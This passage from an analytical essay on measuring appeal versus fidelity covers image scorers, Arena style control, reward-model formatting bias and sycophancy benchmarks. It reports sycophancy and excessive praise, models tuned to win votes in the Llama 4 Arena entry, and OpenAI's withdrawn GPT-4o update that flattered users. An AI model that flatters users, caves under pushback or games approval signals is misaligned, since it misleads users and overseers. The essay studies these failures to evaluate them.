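|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Users who wrote the prompts | Whatever the user preferred | 583,747 choices by 4,375 people |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | An overall ranking, after rating the match to the prompt, image quality and harmlessness | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts |
| HPSv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | For the annotators, aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and coherence together | 1.17 million pairs |

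Each scorer reduces all of this to one number. ImageReward's annotators separately rated how well each picture matched its prompt, but the scorer learned only from their overall rankings. A high score from any of the three therefore doesn't show whether a picture is beautiful, has the right number of apples, or both.

How much weight each quality gets is also unclear. Xu and colleagues gave their annotators written guidance for cases where the criteria conflicted, while Ma and colleagues deliberately set no fixed standard. Ma and colleagues trained only on annotated pairs with a confidence level above 95%. This removes noise, but annotators are more likely to split on pairs in which the prettier picture misses a requirement, so it may also remove many of the pairs that show how people weigh looks against fidelity.

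PickScore predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, better than the outsiders did. It often chose more attractive pictures than CLIP, though Kirstain and colleagues note that these sometimes matched the prompt less well. Still, the users don't seem to have chosen on looks alone, since a popular aesthetics predictor that ignores the prompt scored 56.8% on the same test, no better than guessing. The aesthetics predictor did slightly better than CLIP at predicting the choices of ImageReward's annotators, at 57.4% to 54.8%, so the balance between looks and fidelity probably depends on the voters and the pictures.

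Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, make the opposite complaint. They argue that scorers built on CLIP or on BLIP, a similar model, give rich and attractive pictures scores that are too low. PickScore and ImageReward are both in this group. Their explanation treats a matching score as roughly

score ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v)),

where I(t) is the amount of information in the prompt, I(v) is the amount in the picture, and I(v; t) is the amount they share. Suppose the prompt contains 10 units. A plain picture that captures 8 of them and has 10 units in total scores 8/√(10 × 10), or 0.80. A richer picture that captures 9 of them but has 20 units in total scores 9/√(10 × 20), or 0.64. The richer picture matches the prompt better, but its additional light, texture and scenery lower its score.

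Ba and colleagues had a language model elaborate the prompts from *Pick-a-Pic* and made a new picture from each elaborated prompt. They then checked whether scorers ranked the new picture above the one the user had originally preferred. PickScore did so 75% of the time, ImageReward 58% and CLIP 53%. But the dataset treats the new picture as better because of how it was made, and an elaborated prompt can add things the user never wanted. Ba and colleagues' own combined scorer got all of these pairs right, perhaps partly by learning to recognize the newer pictures. On pairs users had judged themselves, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore.

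Both complaints can be correct, since a scorer that combines appeal and fidelity can overweight appeal in one pair and underweight it in another. Ba and colleagues also trained a scorer that takes only the picture as input. Using such a scorer alongside a checklist would keep appeal and fidelity separate from the start.

### Adjusting votes for style

For chat assistants, researchers have tried to remove the influence of style from votes after the fact. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of the answers to Arena's Bradley-Terry model: the length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The chance that model A's answer beats model B's becomes

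P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + Σ_k γ_k z_k).

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z_k measures how much more of feature k there is in A's answer, and γ_k is the apparent effect of that feature on voters. For length, z starts as

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B),

so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between short answers than between long ones. Li and colleagues then put the features on a common scale. A logistic regression on all the votes estimates the strengths and the coefficients together.

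In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and tone, with a language model classifying the tone of each answer. They published these coefficients:

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.0201 |
| Bold text | 0.0135 |
| Emojis | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
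| Negative tone | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |

Length matters far more than the rest, with a coefficient about eight times that of headers.

Suppose A's answer has 600 tokens, three headers, two lists and six bold passages, while B's has 200 tokens, one header, two lists and two bold passages. The difference divided by the sum is 0.5 for length, headers and bold text, and 0 for lists. Assume that the common scale is in standard deviations and that one standard deviation is 0.25 for every feature. The z values are then 2, 2 and 2, with 0 for lists, and the style terms add up to

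0.2381 × 2 + 0.0290 × 2 + 0.0201 × 0 + 0.0135 × 2 = 0.56.

If the models are equally strong and their answers have the same tone and no emojis, A has a 64% chance of winning. Length alone would give it 62%.

Now suppose A wins. During fitting, a vote raises the winner's estimated strength in proportion to how unexpected the win was. Without style control, the rating model would have given A a 50% chance, so the increase is proportional to 0.50. With style control, it is proportional to only 0.36. If B had won despite its shorter answer, its increase would have been proportional to 0.64. Over many votes, style control therefore lowers the estimated strength of a language model that wins mainly with long answers.

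When Li and colleagues first applied the method, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes similar shifts in another ranking based on votes. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

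### What style control can remove by mistake

A longer answer may win because it is more complete. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. In such cases, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of quality. They acknowledge that their analysis is observational and suggest randomized trials.

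Scale AI's control for loading time carries the same risk. Users tended to prefer the slower answer, and controlling for this moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. Some of the slower answers may also have been better.

Controlling for style can also remove differences in fidelity from the scores. If a user asks for a bulleted list and only one model provides it, the regression counts the list as style. Tone is another likely example. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute to users who asked for a roast. A model that softens the roast should lose the vote, but controlling for tone would count part of that loss as style.

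A style-controlled score leaves out people's liking for length and headers, which is part of appeal, so raw votes measure appeal better. The style-controlled score doesn't measure fidelity either, so fidelity needs a separate check. In 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that factors in accuracy as well as preference, but a factually accurate answer can still ignore half of the request.

### Formatting and reward models

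A more direct way to isolate the effect of formatting is to compare answers that differ only in formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers with a feature such as bold text, removed that feature, and had scorers compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. A scorer with no preference would choose the formatted version about half the time.

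| Scorer | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

ArmoRM scores several qualities of an answer separately, which may be why it showed almost no preference about lists and emojis, but it still favored bold text almost every time. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases, favored lists more strongly than the original did. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current scorers, but the test is easy to repeat on new ones.

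Zhang and colleagues found that both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers with more lists and bold text, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, while people did not. When the goal is to measure appeal, a scorer's preference for bold text is an error only to the extent that it differs from people's.

A small amount of data can bias a reward model toward lists and bold text. Zhang and colleagues started with about 72,000 preference pairs and removed every pair that contained either. A reward model trained on the rest scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. The share rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the share from 57.5% to 88.0%.

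Deleting formatted answers from the training data is a poor way to correct a reward model's bias toward formatting. In one experiment, it removed 57% of the pairs and made the model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues got better results from a model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, whose sum predicts which answer is preferred. Training penalizes any correlation between the quality output and the amount of formatting. This method reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 54.5% with almost no loss of accuracy on other comparisons.

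### The Llama 4 entry on Arena

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena (now Arena). This version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the public model lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

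In response, LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the public version to the site, where several older models outperformed it. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers in those comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

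The experimental version fell in the ranking when Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for style and tone. The coefficient for emojis is slightly negative, so length and enthusiasm are more likely to explain the version's success than emojis are.

The episode shows that a company can tune a model for votes and that the model with the high rank may not be the one people can use. It doesn't show that tuning for votes made the model worse at doing what users asked, because these accounts don't compare the two versions on that. An evaluator could run the published prompts through the public version and score both versions' answers with the same checklists. Any difference might still come from something else in the training.

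A company can also raise its score without tuning its model. Singh, Nan and colleagues entered identical copies of a model on the site and found that a company could gain an advantage just by withdrawing the lower score. A small lead in votes may therefore reflect luck and the choice of which score to keep.

### Does popularity predict fidelity?

Ban and colleagues tested eleven image systems on *Arena-T2I Hard*. Their table lists each system's checklist score, its place in Arena's public ranking, and its rank among the eleven on both measures.

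| System | Checklist score | Rank by checklist | Place on Arena | Rank by votes | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 2 | 8 | 3 | −1 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 4 | 29 | 10 | −6 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 5.5 | 21 | 7 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 5.5 | 14 | 4 | 1.5 |
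| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 7 | 27 | 9 | −2 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 8 | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 9 | 22 | 8 | 1 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 11 | 42 | 11 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how well the two orders agree. With n systems and a difference in rank of d for each, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 76.5) / (11 × 120) = 0.65.

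Arena rank and checklist score are moderately linked. Leaving out the one tied pair, the more popular of two systems also has the higher checklist score in 40 of 54 pairs, compared with about 27 expected by chance. Ban and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write in their abstract that high Arena rankings "fail to predict faithfulness". Their later description of Arena rank as a "weak proxy" is more accurate.

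Eleven systems are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs roughly from 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation rises to 0.79 without Recraft V4 and falls to 0.53 without Ideogram 3. Most of the agreement comes from the extremes, because the three most popular systems are also the three most faithful and the least popular is the least faithful. Among the other seven, the correlation is −0.34. Those seven are close in popularity, with Arena scores spanning only 43 points. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the most popular of the seven has about a 56% chance of beating the least popular.

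Arena's voters see the prompt and can reward a system for following it, so we should expect some link between their votes and prompt-following. The aesthetics ranking in *DynT2I-Eval* had almost no correlation with prompt-following, which fits this explanation, but that comparison involved different systems.

Recraft V4 is the clearest exception. It ranks 29th on Arena but fourth of the eleven systems in fidelity, and it has the highest checklist score on portraits. Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranks 15th on Arena but tenth in fidelity. Their Arena scores imply that Hunyuan would win about 56% of votes against Recraft, yet Hunyuan misses 39% of the requirements in the hard prompts, while Recraft misses 21%.

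Ban and colleagues take such cases as a sign that people sometimes value looks over the details of the prompt. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't include a separate score for each system's looks. The two measures also use different prompts. Arena's ranking covers its users' requests in general, including easy ones where both systems may meet every requirement, leaving only looks to decide the vote. A better test would have people vote on the two systems' pictures for the same hard prompts and then run the checklists on those pictures.

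## Choosing requests where pleasing and obeying conflict

On most requests, the output people like best also does what the user asked. If someone asks for three apples on a wooden table, voters will usually prefer a sharp, well-lit picture of that scene. A generator that follows instructions and one that follows popular taste would therefore draw similar pictures and get similar checklist scores.

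A *conflict request* is one that the most generally liked output would violate, such as a request for a badly blurred picture of apples. A generator that follows popular taste fails this request because it returns a sharp picture. Ordinary benchmarks contain few such requests. If 6 of a benchmark's 300 prompts were conflict requests, a generator that ignored the unpopular requirement in all six would lose at most 2 percentage points, and a small improvement in counting objects could hide the loss. To see the effect, an evaluator has to collect conflict requests and score them separately.

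### Matched pairs and their four scores

A generator that fails a conflict request may simply be bad at drawing the subject. To rule this out, an evaluator can write *matched pairs*, each with an ordinary request and the same request plus an unpopular requirement.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, built 300 pairs for images. They presented a later version at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. Their procedure had five steps:

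1. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs from COCO, a standard image dataset.
2. For each caption, they picked two to four aspects of a picture at random, such as clarity, lighting, color or emotion, and looked up how a guide for human raters describes a bad result on each.
3. A language model, Qwen3-VL, rewrote the caption to ask for those bad results.
4. Each generator drew one picture from the ordinary prompt and one from the altered prompt.
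5. Scorers rated both pictures against both prompts, which gives four scores.

One pair starts from a caption about a man on a snowboard. The altered prompt keeps the man and the snow but asks for warped limbs and harsh, muddy colors. These are the scores from HPSv3, one of the scorers trained on people's choices, for two pictures by Google's Nano Banana:

| | Against the ordinary prompt | Against the altered prompt |
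|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Altered picture | −2.1 | 8.0 |

A scorer that rewards following the prompt should score the ordinary picture higher in the first column and the altered picture higher in the second, where the prompt asks for the flaws. HPSv3 scores the ordinary picture higher in both, by 12.4 points in the first and 4.1 in the second. Asking for the flaws therefore narrows the gap by 8.3 points, which is not enough to outweigh HPSv3's penalty for them.

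This calculation works for any scorer r. If I_o and I_a are the ordinary and altered pictures, and p_o and p_a are their prompts, then

credit for obedience = [r(I_a, p_a) − r(I_o, p_a)] − [r(I_a, p_o) − r(I_o, p_o)].

For the snowboarder, this is −4.1 − (−12.4) = 8.3. Each picture appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so anything the scorer adds for looks alone cancels out. A scorer that ignored the prompt would give a credit of 0.

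The first column can also help show whether a generator left the flaws out. It probably did if the altered picture scores almost as well as the ordinary one against the ordinary prompt. But the size of the drop in score depends on how attractive the ordinary picture was. Playground, which is tuned for attractive pictures, followed the altered prompts less often than Stable Diffusion XL, yet its average drop was slightly larger, 4.2 points against 4.0. Its ordinary pictures had scored almost 3 points higher.

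Guo and colleagues added several flaws at once, so it's unclear which requirement caused a failure. An evaluator building a new set would learn more by adding one flaw at a time.

### How ten generators responded

To measure obedience more directly, Guo and colleagues had Qwen3-VL decide which picture in each pair better matched the altered prompt, or call a tie. They counted each choice of the altered picture as a success. This test is lenient because even a slight advantage counts. In one pair, the prompt asked for an ugly, distorted scene of a boy swinging a bat, and Qwen3-VL chose the altered picture even though it was solid blue.

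The researchers checked the judge against 18 people who together labeled 40 pairs. Agreement was good, with a weighted kappa of 0.80. The weighting treats mistaking a win for a tie as a smaller error than choosing the wrong picture. On the simpler question of whether the generator had succeeded, the judge matched people 85% of the time, though with 40 pairs that figure could be off by about 11 points. The researchers also left out pictures that might upset the raters, so the check provides little evidence about requests for grief or fear.

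The table groups the generators by family.

| Generator | What its developers tuned it for | Success on altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably some general appeal already | 56.0% |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1, an earlier version of HPSv3, and CLIP's matching score | 36.3% |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 59.7% |
| Flux Krea | The taste of its own development team | 78.3% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Base model for comparison | 71.7% |
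| Playground 2.5 | General appeal | 58.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model for comparison | 70.7% |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | Following prompts | 72.3% |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | Predicted preference | 68.7% |
| Nano Banana | Not public | 99.0% |

DanceFlux did worst, failing about 64% of the time. A failure means that the image generated from the altered prompt matched that prompt no better than the image generated from a prompt without the unpopular requirement. Flux Dev, the model DanceFlux was tuned from, failed 44% of the time. Playground also did clearly worse than Stable Diffusion XL.

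Other results suggest that tuning for appeal doesn't always make a system less obedient. Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) followed nearly every altered prompt, and it is also popular, ranking fourth on Arena among the eleven systems that Ban and colleagues compared. Flux Krea was tuned to people's taste and still beat the rest of the Flux family. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because its developers started from a version of Flux that hadn't been tuned for appeal, tuned it lightly, or aimed at one team's taste instead of an average. Because Flux Krea didn't start from Flux Dev, comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of its tuning.

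The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore succeeded on only six fewer prompts than the base model, a difference that could easily be chance (paired test, p = 0.57). For example, the result would look like this if 42 prompts went from success to failure and 36 went the other way. Some switching is expected because each generator drew one picture per prompt from a random starting point.

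Yet the same model's altered pictures became much more conventionally attractive. Their average HPSv3 score against the ordinary captions was 10.7, compared with 6.5 for the base model's pictures, a difference far too large to be chance. The tuning may have softened the flaws without removing them, which would explain both results. A slightly blurred picture still matches a request for heavy blur better than a sharp one does, so the success count wouldn't change. Asking a judge to rate how strong each flaw is would show whether this happened.

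### Scorers and uneven classes

Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on seven scorers. Five were trained on people's preferences, while CLIP and BLIP were trained only to match pictures with text. The results also cover HPS (the predecessor of HPSv2.1 and HPSv3) and, as an outside comparison, GPT-5 Chat. Each received the altered prompt and both pictures. Accuracy is how often it chose the same picture as Qwen3-VL as the better match for the prompt, after the researchers removed ties.

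| Scorer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 85.3% | – |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| HPS | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |

The accuracies are easy to misread because the altered picture is nearly always the right answer. The paper's accuracy and F1 scores together imply that it is right in about 90% to 93% of pairs, since CLIP correctly picked the altered picture in about 90% of all pairs and ImageReward correctly picked the ordinary one in about 7%. A scorer that always chose the uglier picture, without reading the prompt, would get roughly 90%.

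By that standard, PickScore's 85.1% is not evidence that it can judge such requests, and CLIP's 91.3% is only about as good as always picking the altered picture. GPT-5 Chat's 85.3% is also weak support for using Qwen3-VL as a judge, although the researchers lowered that score somewhat by counting ties as votes for the ordinary picture. HPSv3's 38.1% is the most informative result, because a scorer must strongly favor conventional pictures to score that low when the altered picture is nearly always right. Each newer version of HPS also did worse than the one before.

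AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't depend on this split. It is the chance that a scorer favors the altered picture more strongly in a random pair where that picture is right than in a random pair where it is wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5. BLIP and CLIP still rank highest on AUROC and HPSv3 lowest, which supports the paper's claim that the prompts weren't too complex for small models to understand. BLIP's F1 score doesn't fit the split implied by the other scorers' results, so BLIP's exact figures may contain an error.

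An evaluator can avoid the problem by using all four scores. The evaluator first drops pairs in which the generator didn't follow the altered prompt, then takes the picture the scorer rates higher for each prompt. Each picture is the right choice for one of the two prompts. A scorer that ignores the prompt picks the same picture both times, so it gets exactly 50%, whether it gives higher scores to beautiful pictures or ugly ones. HPSv3 also gets 50% on the snowboarder example.

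### Sad faces and famous paintings

Many of the altered prompts specified several flaws, so Guo and colleagues also tested a single unpopular quality. They had Nano Banana draw happy faces and then edit each one to look angry, fearful or sad, with everything else meant to stay the same. When the prompt specified the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the right face in 19% of the pairs for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP chose it in 96%, 79% and 95%.

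The negative faces were all made by editing happy originals. If editing left small defects, HPSv3 may have scored these faces lower for the defects as well as the emotion. Making half of the pairs by editing sad faces into happy ones would separate the two effects.

The generators showed a similar pattern. BLIP scored how well each one's faces expressed the requested emotion. DanceFlux got 0.61 for happy faces, compared with 0.50 for Flux Dev, but 0.27 for angry ones, compared with 0.51. In another test, the researchers gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea one of Nano Banana's successful altered pictures as a starting point, along with the altered prompt. Both made the picture more conventionally attractive, and its HPSv3 score rose by 3.1 points with DanceFlux and 2.2 with Flux Krea. DanceFlux cleaned up a picture that already had the requested flaws, so its failures can't all come from lacking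 a suitable starting picture.

Real paintings also scored badly. Guo and colleagues report that HPSv3 gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.2 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.7. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 3.0. This is weaker evidence about conflict requests, because the scorers were built for generated pictures and may handle any painting poorly. But it suggests that a generator trained on HPSv3 would learn to avoid such styles.

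The researchers also compared pictures of war, pollution and inequality. They describe DanceFlux's versions as too clean and sometimes even warm, and call the effect a form of "censorship", though probably an unintended one. Readers can check this description against the published pictures, but the researchers didn't measure the effect. They argued that nobody could objectively score how critical each picture was.

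### Is blur simply a flaw?

A developer might answer that blur is a defect, not a matter of taste. Nearly everyone who receives a blurred picture is disappointed, and people who type vague prompts usually want something attractive. On this view, a generator that tends to produce pleasing pictures serves its users well.

Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists, and they don't defend flaws that nobody requested. They object to applying that average to someone who has explicitly asked for something else, which they compare to a sorting machine throwing out sour pineapples even when the customer ordered a sour one. They also point out that many people once found Fauvism and Expressionism ugly, and that the Dada movement deliberately used ugliness to confront the First World War.

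Their reply is convincing where the request is explicit, because a system can follow an instruction without giving up a pleasing default. Nano Banana did both. Its ordinary pictures averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, and its altered pictures averaged 2.7 when scored against the same ordinary captions.

The objection is stronger against the test's realism. Few people would ask for a cyclist "lost in visual noise" on a textureless road with no focal point, and a generator might reasonably treat such a prompt as confused. A 64% failure rate on these prompts doesn't mean DanceFlux fails 64% of the users who want something unconventional. To estimate that share, an evaluator could collect real requests for grainy, flat, dark or awkward pictures and pair each with a matching ordinary prompt.

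### Conflict requests for text

Raters tend to favor answers that are long, formatted and agreeable, so someone evaluating text outputs can create requests where pleasing and obeying conflict by asking for the opposite. The last column of this table lists controls, which are similar requirements that most people would like.

| Ordinary request | Unpopular requirement | What to check | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
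| Review my cover letter | List only its weaknesses, with no praise | No sentence praises the letter or its writer, and the weaknesses are real | List only its strengths |
| Why is the sky blue? | Answer in one line | A program counts the lines, and a judge checks the explanation | Answer in three paragraphs |
| Give me ten fitness tips | Use one plain paragraph, with no lists or bold | A program looks for formatting marks, and a judge counts the tips | Use a numbered list with bold headings |
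| I want to launch in May | Argue against me | The reply makes a real case against May and doesn't end by agreeing | Argue for my plan |

Suppose an assistant meets 95% of the control requirements and 70% of the unpopular ones. The 25-point gap is evidence that the assistant avoids unpopular forms, because a general weakness at following instructions would lower both scores.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 requests, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against the habits assistants learn in training. They include requests for code without comments, for deliberate typos, and for ten pieces of fitness advice without lists or separate paragraphs. The table shows some of the English scores.

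| Model | Code without comments | Deliberate flaws in the text | Unusual formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 82.9 | 88.4 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 83.7 | 83.7 | 72.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 80.1 | 83.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 79.7 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-235B (instruct) | 85.4 | 35.7 | 21.7 |

Qwen3-235B's instruct version, which answers without reasoning first, had the highest of these scores for leaving out comments and by far the lowest for unusual formatting. It ranked fifth of 15 models on the ordinary IFEval test but last on this one, so IFEval alone would not have revealed the weakness. The formatting scores are based on only 41 English requests, so differences of a few points mean little. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

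*Inverse IFEval* attributes these failures to the example answers that developers train assistants to imitate, which nearly always follow the same neat conventions. If this is right, an assistant can fail a conflict request without having been trained on votes. The benchmark also has no matched ordinary requests, and some of its tasks are hard for other reasons. One is to write three sentences with exactly one, two and three typos, which takes careful counting as well as a willingness to misspell.

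### Measuring sycophancy

Of these conflicts, researchers have studied disagreement most, usually under the name sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests that define sycophancy differently, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes another test, SYCON Bench.

| Test | What the user does | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Disputes the model's answer to a question | Answers that change from right to wrong |
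| Opinion questions | States a view on politics, philosophy or language research | Replies that repeat the user's view |
| SYCON Bench | Keeps up the pressure over several turns | How soon and how often the model changes position |
| ELEPHANT | Presents themselves in a certain light | Replies that protect the user's self-image too much |

These scores need a baseline. A model with fixed opinions would agree with half of the users if their views were evenly split, so an agreement rate of 50% on the opinion questions may reflect no sycophancy. The evaluator could ask each question twice, with the user taking opposite sides, to see whether the user's view changes the answer. For SycEval, the evaluator could also ask the model to answer again without pushback, because some answers change between attempts anyway.

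*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites earlier work in which asking "are you sure?" flipped an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Phrasing a claim as a question instead of an assertion also changes the score substantially, so scores from differently worded tests are hard to compare. The audit adds that SycEval varies the timing and strength of its pushback together, and that many sycophancy tests rely on judge models that nobody has checked against human judgments.

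Flattery can occur without agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure praise that goes beyond what the user's work deserves. A model first rates the praise in each sentence of a reply and notes whether it concerns the person, the process or the result. The amount the user deserves depends on the quality of the work, V, and the ability one would expect from that user, E, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For each type of praise t,

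deserved praise W_t = α_t · sigmoid(β_t0 + β_tΔ · (V − E))

excess praise X_t = max(0, P_t − W_t),

where P_t is the total praise of that type in the reply. The final score is a weighted sum of the three excesses. The researchers fitted the α, β and weights to their own judgments of which replies praised too much.

Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer each solve the same easy sum, so V is 1 for both, and E is 0.2 for the child and 1 for the engineer. With the made-up values α_t = 1, β_t0 = 0 and β_tΔ = 4, the child deserves 0.96 units of praise and the engineer 0.50. A reply with 0.9 units is fine for the child but 0.4 more than the engineer deserves.

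Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied more by subject than by model. Claude praised too much in 0.3% of its replies about chemistry and 41.9% of its replies about moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its replies about moral reasoning. A test made up only of questions with clear right answers would have found almost no excessive praise.

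Their measure separated excessive from deserved praise with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.4 when it was simply asked to judge. But where praise becomes excessive is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced teachers who independently labeled replies agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.58 and with the researchers at only 0.45 on average, so the rates are more useful for comparing models and subjects than as absolute amounts.

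### When flattery breaks a request

Whether flattery lowers fidelity depends on what the user asked for.

| Request | Reply | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| List only the weaknesses of my essay | Praises the essay, then lists the weaknesses | Fidelity, because the user ruled out praise |
| Be blunt about my business plan | Calls a fatal problem "an area to explore" | Fidelity, because the reply softens the criticism |
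| What is 8 × 9? | "Great question! It's 72." | Unrequested addition, with no loss of fidelity |
| Is my proof correct? (it isn't) | "Yes, and it's elegant." | Truth, and an inferred requirement for an honest verdict |
| Congratulate my son on his first sum | Warm, generous praise | None |

Most sycophancy tests look for replies that wrongly agree with the user or give in to them, like the verdict on the proof, while Vennemeyer and colleagues look for excessive praise. A reply can have either fault without breaking a stated requirement, so scores from these tests shouldn't go into a checklist score. An evaluator can turn such a test into a test of fidelity by adding an explicit requirement, such as "don't change your answer unless I give you a new reason". An answer that changes after a bare "are you sure?" is then both wrong and a breach of the request.

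### What OpenAI's tests missed

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 passed most of the checks the company ran before launch. OpenAI has described the results of each check.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the behavior felt "slightly off" |
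| Sycophancy test as part of the launch process | None existed |

The A/B test compared the new version with the old one using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These all measure appeal, so they are poor at detecting a fault that users like. The update had also added a training reward based on the same kind of clicks, and a model trained to get more approval will probably do better on a test that measures approval, whatever else has changed.

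The experts had the best evidence, but it was vague. They hadn't been told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It now believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night before starting a full rollback on Monday. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, noted that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users.

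Matched pairs of requests would have tested whether users could still get criticism when they asked for it, which the company's account leaves open. An evaluator could have given the old and new versions the same business plans and essays, asking once for feedback and once for weaknesses only. If the new version gave more praise only when asked for feedback, its default would have become more flattering. More praise when asked for weaknesses would mean that the update had also made the model worse at following instructions.

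## Testing whether training for appeal lowers fidelity

Matched requests can show that a new version of a system follows instructions less well than the old one, but not why, because a product update usually changes several things at once. To learn whether training for appeal caused the loss, someone has to repeat the training and change only the reward.

### A controlled experiment

The experiment has six requirements:

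1. *One starting model.* Every run begins from an identical copy.
2. *One reward per run.* One copy trains on an appeal score such as PickScore, another on a checklist score, and a third on both.
3. *Equal budgets.* All runs use the same prompts, the same number of outputs per prompt and the same number of updates.
4. *Outside measures.* At regular intervals, the evaluator scores both appeal and fidelity on new prompts, with scorers that no run used as a reward.
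5. *Several seeds.* The evaluator repeats each run with different random seeds, because two runs with the same reward can end in different places.
6. *A plot against distance.* The horizontal axis shows how far each copy has moved from the starting model, usually as the KL divergence.

The run trained on the checklist score is a control. Training on constraints alone made assistants worse at the task even though it didn't reward appeal, so any narrow reward might lower fidelity. If fidelity falls under the appeal reward but not in the control, appeal is a much more likely cause.

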